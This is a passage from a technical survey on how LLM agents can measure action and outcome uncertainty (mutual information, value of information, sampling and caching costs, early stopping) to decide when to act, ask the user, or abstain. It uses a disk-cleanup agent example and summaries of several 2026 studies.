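A designer who measures both action disagreement and outcome disagreement needs to know how they combine and what the agent should do when they differ.

### How the two kinds of disagreement add up

Suppose the policy draws an action A and the world model then draws a predicted outcome O for that action. Across many draws, the outcomes may vary because the actions differ or because one action has several possible results. An identity from information theory separates these two sources of variation. The situation s is fixed, so the formulas omit it.

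Oh and colleagues split the entropy of a whole turn into an action term and an outcome term. The same entropy can also be split in the other order:

H(A, O) = H(A) + Σ p(a) H(O | a)

H(A, O) = H(O) + H(A | O)

Here p(a) is the share of samples that propose action a, and H(O | a) is the outcome disagreement for that action. H(A | O) is the average uncertainty that remains about the action once the outcome is known. Setting the two expressions equal gives

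H(O) = H(A) − H(A | O) + Σ p(a) H(O | a)

The difference H(A) − H(A | O) is the mutual information between action and outcome, written I(A;O), so

H(O) = I(A;O) + Σ p(a) H(O | a)

I(A;O) is the part of the spread in outcomes that comes from choosing different actions. The sum is the disagreement among outcomes for each action, averaged over the actions.

I(A;O) never exceeds H(A), because it equals H(A) minus an average of entropies, and entropies can't be negative. Seeing the outcome can at most reveal which action the agent took. I(A;O) equals H(A) when each outcome could have come from only one action. It is zero when every action leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

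If each action has only one possible outcome, I(A;O) is the entropy of the actions after grouping them by result. Suppose four samples out of ten propose one delete command, three propose a different command that deletes the same files, and three propose archiving the files. H(A) is 1.09 nats. Seven samples lead to deletion and three to archiving, so I(A;O) is 0.61 nats. The remaining 0.48 nats come from disagreement between the two delete commands, which have the same result.

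To estimate these quantities, the software samples ten next actions, groups them, samples ten predictions for each distinct action, and sorts all the predictions into one common set of groups. Grouping each action's predictions separately would not show whether two actions have the same result. Small samples tend to inflate I(A;O). If two equally popular actions each have a 60% chance of success, ten predictions for each might split 7 to 3 and 5 to 5, which gives an estimate of 0.02 when the true value is zero. A threshold for I(A;O) should therefore be somewhat above zero.

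*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies the same identity to ambiguous questions, with clarifications in place of actions. For the question "Who is the president of this country?", a clarification might specify the US. The mutual information between clarification and answer estimates the uncertainty caused by the question's ambiguity, and the average entropy that remains after clarification estimates the uncertainty caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. The user can reduce the first by rewording the question, while reducing the second requires giving the model more information.

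The meaning of the mutual information depends on what the designer varies. In the ensemble method, which varies the model, it measures the model's lack of knowledge. Hou and colleagues tried a version of that method that takes less compute, changing the examples in the prompt, and found that the resulting estimate of ambiguity hardly differed between ambiguous and unambiguous questions.

### An agent told to free disk space

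Suppose a user tells an agent to free disk space on a server. The designer samples ten next actions and ten outcome predictions for each distinct action, grouping the predictions by what changes on the disk. The action gate and the outcome gate each fire when their entropy is above 0.5. Consider four possible results:

- **Temporary files:** All ten samples empty the temporary folder, and every prediction says that only temporary files disappear.
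- **Read-only commands:** Five samples list the largest folders and five report how full each disk is. Every prediction says that nothing changes.
- **Cleanup script:** All ten samples run the same script. Six predictions say that it removes only cached files, and four say that it also deletes files uploaded by users.
- **Delete or archive:** Five samples delete last year's logs and five move them to cheaper storage. The ten predictions for each action agree.

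| Samples | H(A) | Outcome disagreement for the proposed action | I(A;O) | Gate that fires | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | 0 | 0 | 0 | neither | act |
| Read-only commands | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | action | act on either |
| Cleanup script | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | outcome | inspect, try in a copy or abstain |
| Delete or archive | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | action | ask which result the user wants |

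The action gate shouldn't fire for the read-only commands, because either one is safe and the agent can run the other at the next step. This conclusion depends on grouping predictions by changes to the disk. If the designer grouped them by the text each command prints, the two commands would have different outcomes and I(A;O) would be 0.69.

An agent with only an action gate would run the cleanup script, because all ten samples chose it. The outcome gate correctly stops the agent. Sampling more actions would not help, and an arbiter would have only one candidate. The agent is uncertain about what the script does, so it should find out or not run the script.

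The action gate correctly fires when the samples split between deleting and archiving, but it responds the same way to the harmless split between read-only commands, because H(A) is 0.69 in both cases. Outcome disagreement doesn't separate the two cases either, since it is zero for every action. To tell them apart, the designer has to compare predictions across actions, either by computing I(A;O) or by checking whether the proposed actions have the same predicted result.

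A high I(A;O) shows that the choice of action matters, but not whether the user has to make it. If the user has already said to keep all logs, deleting them is a mistake that an arbiter or a larger model could catch. The agent should ask the user only if the instructions leave the choice open.

Both sources of spread can also occur at once. Suppose five samples archive the logs, with no outcome disagreement, and five run the cleanup script. The predicted outcomes are 50% archived logs, 30% cleared cache and 20% deleted uploads, which gives H(O) = 1.03. I(A;O) accounts for 0.69 of this and the average outcome disagreement for 0.34. The gate on the script should still use the script's own outcome disagreement, 0.67.

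A gate could apply the checks in this order:

1. Sample next actions and group them.
2. Predict the outcomes of the distinct actions and merge actions that lead to the same result.
3. If several results remain, choose among them using the instructions, an arbiter or the user.
4. Before executing the chosen action, check its own outcome disagreement. If it is high, inspect, try the action in a copy or abstain.

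### Finding out what an action will do

An agent can often reduce outcome disagreement with a read-only step. In the disk example, it could search the script for the path of the uploads folder. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) studies agents that can either act on the task or probe the environment to check one of their stored beliefs. It compares several rules for when to probe, including never, at random, at regular intervals and when the model reports that it is unsure. Probing may leave fewer steps for the task, so a more accurate picture of the environment doesn't guarantee more completed tasks.

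Inspection helps only if there is a fact to discover, and outcome disagreement alone doesn't show whether there is one. If the script always does the same thing, the 6-4 split comes from the model's ignorance, which reading the script can fix. But if the script deletes files depending on the server's load at the time, reading it may not tell the agent what will happen today.

Trying the action in a copy of the environment replaces predictions with an actual result. MLE-World similarly runs programs whose outcome is uncertain, which is safe because a crash only wastes time. A copy is useful only if it matches the real server in the respects that matter. For example, if the copy lacks the uploaded files, a test of the script would show nothing wrong. When neither inspection nor a copy is possible, the agent should abstain or hand the decision to someone who knows the script.

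### Robots that group actions by predicted result

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, come closest to testing the idea that actions should be compared by their results. Their system, Uncertainty-aware Policy Steering (UPS), controls a robot arm as follows:

1. The robot's policy samples ten sequences of movements.
2. A world model predicts the images the camera would record during each sequence, and a vision-language model (a model that processes both images and text) describes each predicted result in words.
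3. The software groups descriptions with the same meaning. One description from each group becomes an option in a multiple-choice question, together with "none of the above".
4. Another vision-language model assigns a probability to each option, and conformal prediction, the method KnowNo uses, decides which options to keep.
5. If one movement remains, the robot executes it. If several options remain, the robot asks the user a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and correct the movement, then uses the correction to improve the policy.

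A robot can grasp a cup in many ways, so its sampled movements may differ even when it needs no help. UPS requests physical help only when none of the predicted results fits the task. Yuan and colleagues compared UPS with a method that requests help when an ensemble of policies disagrees about the movement, and with one in which a person watches and decides when to step in. The table shows the average share of each run's steps that required a person, counting a question to the user as one step.

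| Task | UPS | Disagreement among policies | Person watches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in one of two bins | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Insert a block in one of two holes | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Place a nut on a peg, simulated | 0.058 | 0.27 | 0.20 |

UPS needed far less help than the ensemble method in all three settings. Part of the difference may come from choosing the best of ten movements rather than from the uncertainty signal. The ensemble method also measured disagreement among different policies rather than among samples from one policy.

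Asking questions helped mainly when the instruction was ambiguous. On the cup task, an earlier system that chose among predicted results without calibrated uncertainty raised success by 45 percentage points for clear instructions but only 15 for ambiguous ones. UPS's questions added another 15 points for ambiguous instructions, or three more successes in 20 trials.

UPS makes one prediction per sampled movement, so it couldn't detect a case like the cleanup script, where predictions for the same action differ. Its statistical guarantee also assumes that the descriptions match what the movements would do.

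### Why the stakes have to enter

Chow's rejection rule weighs the chance of error against the losses, while entropy depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes. Suppose losing the users' uploads costs 100 units and interrupting the user with a question costs 2. With a 40% chance that the script deletes the uploads, the expected loss from running it is

0.4 × 100 = 40

The agent should ask, because 40 is much more than 2. Now suppose the six-to-four split is about whether the script leaves behind an empty folder, which costs 1 unit. The entropy is still 0.67, but the expected loss is

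0.4 × 1 = 0.4

The agent should run the script, because a question would cost five times as much as the expected loss. An entropy gate would treat both cases alike.

Like Chow's rule, this comparison assumes that asking removes the loss. That holds only if the user knows whether the script deletes uploads or can say that the uploads don't matter. If the user can answer only half the time and the agent otherwise runs the script, asking reduces the expected loss by 20 instead of 40. If the user knows nothing about the script, asking doesn't reduce the loss at all.

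#### The value of an answer

The comparison also assumes that the agent would otherwise run the script, but a more complete calculation includes the option of doing nothing. Suppose freeing the disk space is worth 10 units. Running the script now is worth 10 − 40 = −30 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent asks and runs the script only when the uploads are safe, the result is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, or 4 after subtracting 2 for the question. The answer is worth 6, not 40, to an agent that would otherwise do nothing, which is still enough to justify asking.

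In the empty-folder case, the user's answer is worth nothing. Running the script is worth 10 if it leaves no folder and 9 if it does, so the agent would run it whatever the user said. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states more generally that an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its authorization, or the value of its later actions. Authorization is a separate reason to ask, because an agent that already knows the script will delete the uploads may still need permission to run it.

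*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) applies similar reasoning in a benchmark called Ask2Decide. An agent must make a plan, and a simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the records. Each task is an optimization problem, so a program can calculate how much worse the plan could be if a fact stays unknown. The benchmark also includes control facts that don't change the best plan, so it can distinguish agents that ask useful questions from agents that ask about everything.

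Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn the calculation into a gate for language-model agents. Let b be the agent's beliefs about what the user wants, and let V(b) be the expected value of the best action under those beliefs. The value of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, and b_y is the agent's beliefs after hearing y. The agent asks the question with the highest value if that value exceeds the cost of asking. Otherwise it acts. A language model estimates the beliefs, predicts the user's answers and revises the beliefs for each one.

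Dong and colleagues tested the gate on two guessing games in which the agent asks questions before answering. A correct answer earned 1 point for identifying an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease. In an example where each question carried a penalty of 0.05 in both games, the gate let the agent keep asking about the disease for several rounds after a gate based on a confidence threshold had stopped it. The table shows the total value over both games for Gemini 2.5 Flash at different penalties, compared with the best rival method.

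| Cost per question | Value-of-information gate | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until confidence reaches 0.9) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (ask until confidence reaches 0.9) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (always ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until confidence reaches 0.5) |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

Which rival did best depended on the cost of asking, so a designer would have to retune a fixed rule whenever that cost changed. Dong and colleagues chose the rivals' settings after trying nine values, which makes the gate's lead at low costs more impressive. But the gate lost at the two highest costs, and at a cost of 0.20 it did worse than never asking, which suggests that the model overestimated the value of its questions. The model's confidence was also less well calibrated for diseases than for animals, and any error in its beliefs carries over into its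 estimate of a question's value.

#### When the user can correct a mistake

The harm from a mistake also depends on whether someone can undo it. If the script moves uploads to a recovery folder and the user can restore them for a loss of 3 units, the expected loss is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. This is less than the loss from asking a question, so the agent should run the script and let the user correct it if necessary.

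*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that compares asking the user a question with acting immediately. A language model lists what the user might mean and weights each possibility. REVOIR then simulates the user's answer to a question and estimates how good the agent's next action would be with that answer. It also estimates the value of acting immediately, including any correction the user might make afterwards. The agent asks only if asking has the higher value after subtracting penalties. In a question-answering test where users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR often estimated that asking had no advantage over acting and being corrected.

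On ADAPT, a set of household tasks in which the agent should follow a user's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about 6 points higher than an agent that always asked. Another language model simulated the user, so the results don't show how real users would respond.

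Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also argue against choosing questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, because a question can remove a great deal of uncertainty about something that doesn't affect the task. The same objection applies to I(A;O), which measures whether two actions have different results but not whether the difference matters. Choosing between two archive folders for the logs gives the same 0.69 as choosing between deleting and archiving them.

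### Systems that separate kinds of uncertainty

Two systems from 2026 divide an agent's uncertainty into parts and respond to each part differently. Both use the model's stated confidence instead of agreement among repeated samples. Neither predicts outcomes repeatedly or directly compares action disagreement with outcome disagreement.

#### Action confidence and request uncertainty

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) separates uncertainty about the action from uncertainty about what the user wants. At each step the agent writes its reasoning and then rates its request uncertainty from 0 to 1. A rating of 0 means the request specifies everything, 0.5 means it leaves at least one choice open, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent then writes an action and rates its confidence that the action will help complete the task. If request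 uncertainty is 0.5 or higher, the agent asks for clarification instead of taking the action.

In the disk example, a request uncertainty rating could detect that the user hasn't said whether to delete or archive the logs. It would not detect the risk from the cleanup script, because the request may be clear while the script's effects are unknown. Low action confidence might reflect that risk, but the agent uses only request uncertainty to decide whether to stop.

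Matsnev tested five language models on shopping and household tasks. In half the tasks, the instructions lacked some detail, such as a product's color or the object to move. If the agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the complete instructions. The two baselines used only one confidence rating, and one also kept earlier ratings in the agent's context. The table shows averages over the five models, calculated from the reported results. F1 combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete tasks in which the agent asked, and ranges from 0 to 1.

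| Method | F1, shopping | F1, household | Task success, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence rating | 0.18 | 0.39 | 28.6% |
| One rating, kept in context | 0.21 | 0.50 | 27.8% |
| Separate ratings | 0.46 | 0.68 | 27.0% |

The separate ratings identified incomplete requests much better than a single rating did, but their absolute scores were modest. Half the tasks were incomplete, so an agent that always asked would have an F1 of about 0.67. The separate ratings did no better than this on household tasks and worse on shopping tasks, where the agent's decision to ask or not was correct only 49% of the time on average.

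Results also varied widely between models. On shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 reached an F1 of 0.76, while GPT-5.1 scored 0.15 and asked for clarification in only about one in ten of the incomplete tasks.

The lower task success suggests that the extra ratings may distract the agent from the task. Matsnev found failed runs in which the agent spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the action. Chance could explain much of the small average fall, from 28.6% to 27.0%. GPT-5.1's success rate fell more on some benchmarks, including from 32.1% to 19.2% on simulated websites, but rose slightly on the standard household tasks.

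Action confidence was also too high for all five models on every benchmark. A designer therefore couldn't use it directly as the probability in an expected-loss calculation. Matsnev left out repeated sampling because of its cost and delay, so the experiment doesn't show whether disagreement among samples would have identified the incomplete requests more accurately.

#### WebUncertainty

*WebUncertainty* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) uses uncertainty both to plan a web task and to choose individual actions. Before planning, a model rates how unfamiliar and complex the rest of the task is. If the rating is at or below a threshold, the agent writes a complete plan and starts with its first goal. Otherwise, it chooses only the next goal, so it can adapt as it learns more about the website.

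To choose actions, the agent uses Monte Carlo tree search. A model proposes K candidate actions and gives each one a confidence rating c. The software divides each rating by their sum to get shares, then calculates the entropy of the shares and divides it by log K, so that the result, H_norm, lies between 0 and 1. With E as the average of the ratings, the two uncertainty scores are

EU = 1 − E

AU = H_norm × E

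EU stands for epistemic uncertainty, which means uncertainty from lack of knowledge. AU stands for aleatoric uncertainty, which usually means randomness but here means competition between plausible actions. Three pairs of ratings show how the scores behave:

| Ratings of two candidate actions | EU | AU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.23 |

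In the third pair, the agent is confident in one action and has correctly rejected the other, but EU is much higher than when both actions look good. This is a weakness because the score depends on how many poor alternatives the model happens to list. The scores also can't distinguish the two read-only disk commands from the choice between deleting and archiving, since the model could reasonably rate both actions at 0.9 in either case.

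After the search tries an action, another model scores the resulting situation. If the score is below a threshold, the response depends on the two uncertainties:

| EU | AU | Response |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | apply a large penalty (−5) so that the search avoids this path |
| high | low | apply a small penalty (−1) and go back to explore other branches |
| low | high | keep the score and try another candidate action |
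| low | low | give a reward of 0 and generate new candidate actions |

All four responses change how the agent searches, and none has it ask the user or abstain. The large penalty may be rare. Because H_norm is at most 1, AU can't exceed 1 − EU, so the two scores can't both be above 0.5.

On the 812 tasks of WebArena, WebUncertainty succeeded on 46.9% with GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 43.1% for the strongest baseline, AgentOccam. On 129 live-website tasks from WebVoyager, WebUncertainty succeeded on 65.9% and AgentOccam on 64.3%, a difference of two tasks. With Qwen-Max, the lead was 1.7 percentage points on WebArena and 4.7 on WebVoyager.

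Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using Qwen-Max. Without the action uncertainty scores, success fell by 3.4 points on WebArena and 9.3 points on WebVoyager. Always writing a complete plan lowered success by only 0.9 points on WebArena but by 7.0 on WebVoyager. The scores therefore seem to help the search, although the WebVoyager results may be somewhat optimistic. They chose the thresholds that gave the best success rate there, 63.6%, by trying several values on the same benchmark, and other values of the planning threshold gave between 56.6% and 62.8%.

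## What the sampling costs inside an agent loop

Checking both signals at a step takes many model calls. Suppose the software samples N next actions, K distinct actions remain after grouping, and the world model makes M outcome predictions for each of them. The step then takes

N + K × M

calls, not counting any that merge or judge the samples. With N = 5, K = 3 and M = 5, that is 20 calls a step and 400 calls for a task of 20 steps. An agent that samples nothing extra makes 20 calls.

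Outcome predictions account for 300 of the 400 calls. Predicting outcomes only for the chosen action reduces the total to 200. If the software also skips predictions for actions that don't change state, and one step in five changes state, the total is 20 × 5 + 4 × 5 = 120. Sampling only one action per step as well reduces it to 40, but then action disagreement can't be measured.

Software that makes these savings by predicting the outcome of only one action can't detect when two competing actions lead to the same result, so harmless disagreements still go to the arbiter or the user. It also has to identify which actions change something. That is easy when reading and writing are separate tools, but harder when the agent clicks on web pages or runs shell commands, because the same tool does both.

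### What one call costs

Language model calls are priced by the token, and the tokens the model writes (output) cost more than the tokens it reads (input). The model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent sends the whole history again at every step. If the prompt starts at 5,000 tokens and grows by 3,000 a step, it reaches 62,000 tokens at step 20, and the model has read 670,000 tokens in total by then. Each extra sample at a step requires the model to read that step's prompt again.

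Prompt caching makes the repetition cheaper. The provider stores the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when a later call starts with exactly the same text. According to Anthropic's *Pricing* page, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and rereading it costs 0.1 times the normal price on most models and 0.05 times on Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI's guide to prompt caching gives an example in which ten calls with the same prompt cost 2.15 times the price of reading it once, instead of 10 times.

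The discount for reread input doesn't apply to output. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens of normal input, $0.20 per million of reread input and $20 per million of output, so one output token costs as much as 100 reread ones. A sampled click with its reasoning may take 500 output tokens, while a predicted web page takes about 2,500, Anthropic's figure for an average page.

The table applies these prices to the 20-step task, assuming the agent's own model uses the same prompt to propose actions and predict outcomes, and every call after the first at a step reuses the stored text. In the last column, the model writes a 250-token description of what changes instead of predicting the page.

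| Design | Calls | No caching | Caching | Caching, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action sample | 20 | $2.88 | $0.63 | – |
| Five action samples | 100 | $14.40 | $1.97 | – |
| Five action samples, five predictions for each of three actions | 400 | $69.60 | $18.98 | $5.48 |
| Five action samples, five predictions at state-changing steps | 120 | $18.08 | $3.10 | $2.20 |
| One action sample, five predictions at state-changing steps | 40 | $6.56 | $1.77 | $0.87 |

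Cost depends only loosely on the number of calls. With caching, 40 calls that include 20 predicted pages cost almost as much as 100 calls that only propose actions. In the 400-call design, shortening the predictions saves more than any change to the action samples could.

A smaller world model saves even more money. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.50 per million output tokens for prompts of this length, so the 300 page predictions in the 400-call design would cost about $0.50 instead of $17. Whether a small model predicts well enough depends on the environment. MLE-World's small model predicted well enough on machine-learning programs, but only after extensive training.

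### Keeping the cache useful when samples run in parallel

In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured caching in a research agent that repeatedly searched the web. They ran 40 sessions per setting on each of four models, with 10,000 tokens of fixed instructions at the start of the prompt. The best setting for each model cut the cost by 41% to 80% and the wait before the response began by 6% to 31%. Caching the whole context, including search results, made GPT-4o's wait 8.8% longer than with no caching. Lumer and colleagues think this is due to the overhead of storing results that later calls don't reuse. Their agent drew one sample per step. An agent that draws five has more reason to store the newest result, because it rereads that result four times straight away.

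The stored text helps only if the new prompt begins identically. According to OpenAI's guide, the tool definitions must match too, so it recommends leaving them in place and turning off tool use with a setting when a call shouldn't use tools. A designer who uses the agent's model as the world model should therefore keep the prompt as it is and add "predict the result of this action" at the end. Putting separate instructions at the top would mean paying full price for the history on every prediction.

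Parallel samples can miss the cache too. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that the system stores a new prompt only once the response to it begins. If five samples start together, they can all read the earlier history from the cache, but each must process and store the newest 3,000 tokens itself. In the example, this raises the price of five action samples from $1.97 to about $3.16. Sending one call first and the other four as soon as its response begins avoids most of the increase. OpenAI also lets developers store a prompt in advance without generating a response. Its guide warns that above 15 requests a minute, some may go to machines that don't hold the stored text. The 400-call design makes 20 requests in a single step.

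Parallel sampling mainly saves time. If each call takes ten seconds, a 20-step task with 400 calls takes 67 minutes when the calls run one after another. Outcome predictions can't start until the actions are known, so a step that uses both signals needs at least two rounds of calls. If every round is fully parallel, the task takes about 400 seconds, compared with 200 for an agent that samples nothing extra. Handing a decision to a person can also make the next step more expensive, because Anthropic's prompt cache expires by default five minutes after its last use and the person may take longer to answer.

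### Stopping when the answer is clear

The software can also draw samples one at a time and stop once the remaining samples can't change the gate's decision. With the five-sample margin gate in CATTS and a threshold of 0.5, the agent executes an action if at least four samples agree. If the first four agree, the software can skip the fifth. If the first three all differ, no action can reach four votes, so the software can call the arbiter immediately and save two samples.

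Other rules stop when the leading answer is probably the model's most likely one. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Strategic Self-Consistency*, set out a rule from 2023 that compares only the two most common answers. Let a be the count of the first and b the count of the second. If q is the unknown chance that a sample gives the first answer rather than the second, and every value of q is equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the first answer really is the more likely one is

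P = ∫ q^a (1 − q)^b dq from ½ to 1, divided by the same integral from 0 to 1

Three samples that all agree give P = 0.94, and four give 0.97. If the required probability is 0.95, the software would stop after four unanimous samples. If one sample disagreed, it would need six matching samples to stop.

This probability is an approximation and does not limit how often the rule picks the wrong answer. Qiu and colleagues also describe a rule that does limit its error rate. To keep that rate at or below 5%, it needs eight unanimous samples when there are two possible answers and ten when there are four. The designer has to state the number of possible answers in advance, which is awkward for an agent that can type any text into a search box.

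Early stopping greatly reduces the number of samples used on reasoning questions. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) cut the average from 16 samples to 6.7 over five benchmarks, with accuracy within 0.4 points of the full vote. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) cites an earlier method that used up to 7.9 times fewer samples and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. It also argues that strong models gain little from repeated samples, since a model that solves 98% of a test's problems on the first attempt rarely needs a second. An agent that starts from five samples per step can save fewer samples than these methods did.

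Early stopping also conflicts with parallel sampling. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) points out that these methods generate samples in sequence and that each sample has to run to the end. Four calls in sequence take four times as long as five in parallel. A designer could compromise by drawing three samples in parallel and two more only if the three disagree. *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) considers stopping when two samples agree, one produced by reasoning in words and the other by writing a program. Agreement between two different methods should be better evidence than agreement between two runs of the same method, but two samples are still very little evidence for a decision.

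A provider that sells repeated sampling as a service decides when to stop, so it can overcharge if it bills for each sample. Suppose the stopping rule ends sampling after the answers A, A, A, A. Qiu and colleagues show that a dishonest provider can draw one more sample, get B, and report A, A, A, B, A. That sequence doesn't meet the stopping rule until two more A's are added, so the customer pays for seven samples instead of four. All seven samples are genuine, and the best statistical audit that Qiu and colleagues considered still left room for overcharging. Designers avoid this problem if their own software draws the samples.

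### How many samples a rare outcome needs

Early stopping is suitable for finding the most common answer but not for finding a rare one. If a world model predicts an outcome with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in M samples is

1 − (1 − p)^M

An outcome with a 10% probability appears at least once in five samples with probability 0.41, in ten with 0.65 and in 29 with 0.95. The table gives the same calculation for other probabilities.

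| Probability of the outcome | Seen in 5 samples | Seen in 10 samples | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.83 | 0.97 | 9 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.65 | 29 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.40 | 59 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 299 |

For small probabilities, the number in the last column is about 3 / p. A gate with five predictions is therefore reasonable for outcomes that are nearly as likely as not, such as the six-to-four split over the cleanup script, but it protects poorly against rare harm. If the predictions are accurate and four actions in a task each have a 10% chance of deleting something important, the agent causes an average of 0.4 such deletions per task. Stopping whenever at least one of five predictions shows the deletion reduces this only to 0.24. With 29 predictions, it falls to about 0.02.

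Sampling 29 outcome predictions at each of four state-changing steps adds 116 calls to a task. In the earlier price example, with one action sample per step and predictions that describe only the changes, the total is about $2.00. Five action samples at every step cost roughly the same, so a designer more worried about rare harm than about wrong choices could spend the money on predictions instead.

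More samples also cause more false alarms. If the world model predicts harm in 2% of samples for a safe action, a gate that blocks on a single prediction of harm will block that action 10% of the time with five samples and 44% of the time with 29. Requiring two or three predictions of harm reduces false alarms, but the gate then needs more samples to catch the same harm.

Extra samples help only if the gate counts harmful predictions. An entropy gate with a threshold of 0.5 would still allow an action whose predicted outcomes split exactly 90 to 10.

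A single call would be enough to detect a 10% chance of a crash from the probabilities behind MLE-World's one-token score, but only if the designer can list the harmful outcomes in advance and the model's probabilities are reasonably accurate.

### Scores that need no extra samples

The gate that needs the least computation uses the probabilities of the words the agent has already written. In ReDAct's test on single household steps, scores based on these probabilities identified bad steps slightly better than disagreement among sampled actions did. Word probabilities did less well in the web experiments of Lee and colleagues, who used them in addition to sampling. They adapted DeepConf, a method that uses the probabilities to weight or discard samples before a vote. With ten samples, the best version of DeepConf reached 43.8% on WebArena-Lite, compared with 43.2% for plain voting. On Online-Mind2Web,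 its versions scored between 18.3% and 24.7%, below the 27.4% achieved by using an arbiter at every step.

A designer can combine the two approaches by sampling only when a score that takes little compute is high. If the score flags four steps out of 20 and the software then draws four more actions at each, the task takes 36 calls instead of the 100 needed to draw five actions at every step. However, sampling can't catch bad steps that the score misses. If the score flags 70% of bad steps, sampling detects 70% of the bad steps it checks, and their errors are independent, the combination catches only 49%.

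An action score that takes little compute is also a poor trigger for outcome predictions, because the agent can assign high confidence to an action without being able to predict its result. The type of action is a better trigger, and it takes no extra compute where the tools already separate reading from writing.

### Letting the agent decide when to simulate

A designer could instead offer the world model to the agent as a tool and let the agent decide when a prediction is worth making. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, tested this with nine models that read both images and text. The agent tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding an object in a 3D building, moving things with a robot arm, and pushing boxes to target squares in the puzzle game Sokoban. The reported percentages correspond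 to 684 episodes per model.

In these tasks the world model was a copy of the real environment. When the agent asked to simulate a move, the software carried it out in the copy and returned up to three images of the result. Because the predictions were accurate, the experiment tested how well agents use a world model rather than the quality of the model itself.

Each model attempted the tasks in three settings: without the world model, with optional use of it, and with a prompt instructing it to simulate before acting. The last column of the table gives the share of episodes in the optional setting in which the model simulated at least once.

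| Model | Success without tool | Tool optional | Tool required | Episodes with a simulation, tool optional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
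| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

An optional world model lowered success by four to eight points for six of the nine models. The two GPT-5 models gained one or two points, which could easily be chance. Requiring simulations lowered overall success for every model. GPT-5 benefited most clearly on the frozen lake, where its success rose from 77% to 89% with the optional tool and 91% with the required one, but that game had only 64 episodes.

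How often a model used the tool didn't match how much it needed it. Llama 4 Maverick simulated in almost every episode and lost the most performance, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the weakest model, hardly simulated at all. Models that simulated more often within an episode also succeeded less often, which Qian and colleagues read as a sign of unresolved confusion. Harder episodes would produce the same pattern, since they give a model more reason to simulate and more ways to fail.

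Qian and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs of runs and label why the world model had helped or hurt. Its main label matched human judgement in 82% of 60 cases. Simulations helped mostly by improving the plan or the agent's understanding of its situation. They hurt when the agent got stuck in loops, kept replanning or misread the predicted images. Agents also tended to simulate only the action they already favoured, so a simulation could make them more confident in a wrong guess.

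The experiment probably made the tool look worse than it was, because simulations counted towards the limit of 15 turns per episode. When GPT-4o mini had to simulate, it did so 12.3 times per episode on average and used 14.4 turns, which left about two for real actions. Its fall to 4% success therefore reflects the turn limit as much as its use of predictions.

Some differences between the settings had nothing to do with simulation. Qwen2.5-VL-72B simulated in only one of 300 navigation episodes, yet the outcome changed in 31% of them, about half for the better and half for the worse. Most of those changes must come from ordinary variation between runs or from the longer prompt that describes the tool. The longer prompt may also partly explain the six declines with an optional tool.

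In a second test, the models answered questions about images and could ask a video generator to show what a scene would look like after some change. Five of the nine models used it for fewer than 1% of questions, and GPT-5 never did. Having the tool as an option changed each model's average accuracy by at most one point.

The study doesn't measure outcome disagreement, because each simulation returned one result. It is relevant to whether the agent should decide when to simulate or software should do so by a fixed rule, such as before every state-changing action. A fixed rule doesn't rely on the agent to judge when it needs help, and the software can keep predictions out of the agent's context and avoid counting them toward its turn limit. Qian and colleagues did not test such a rule. They suggest having the agent propose several candidates, simulate each and compare the results, instead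 of checking a single guess. With an accurate simulator, one prediction per candidate is enough, so three candidates would add three simulations to a step.

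## When every sample agrees and the agent is wrong

Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of how often a model would choose an action or predict an outcome, but it doesn't show whether either is right. If a model has learned something false, both kinds of disagreement can stay at zero while the agent makes a serious mistake.

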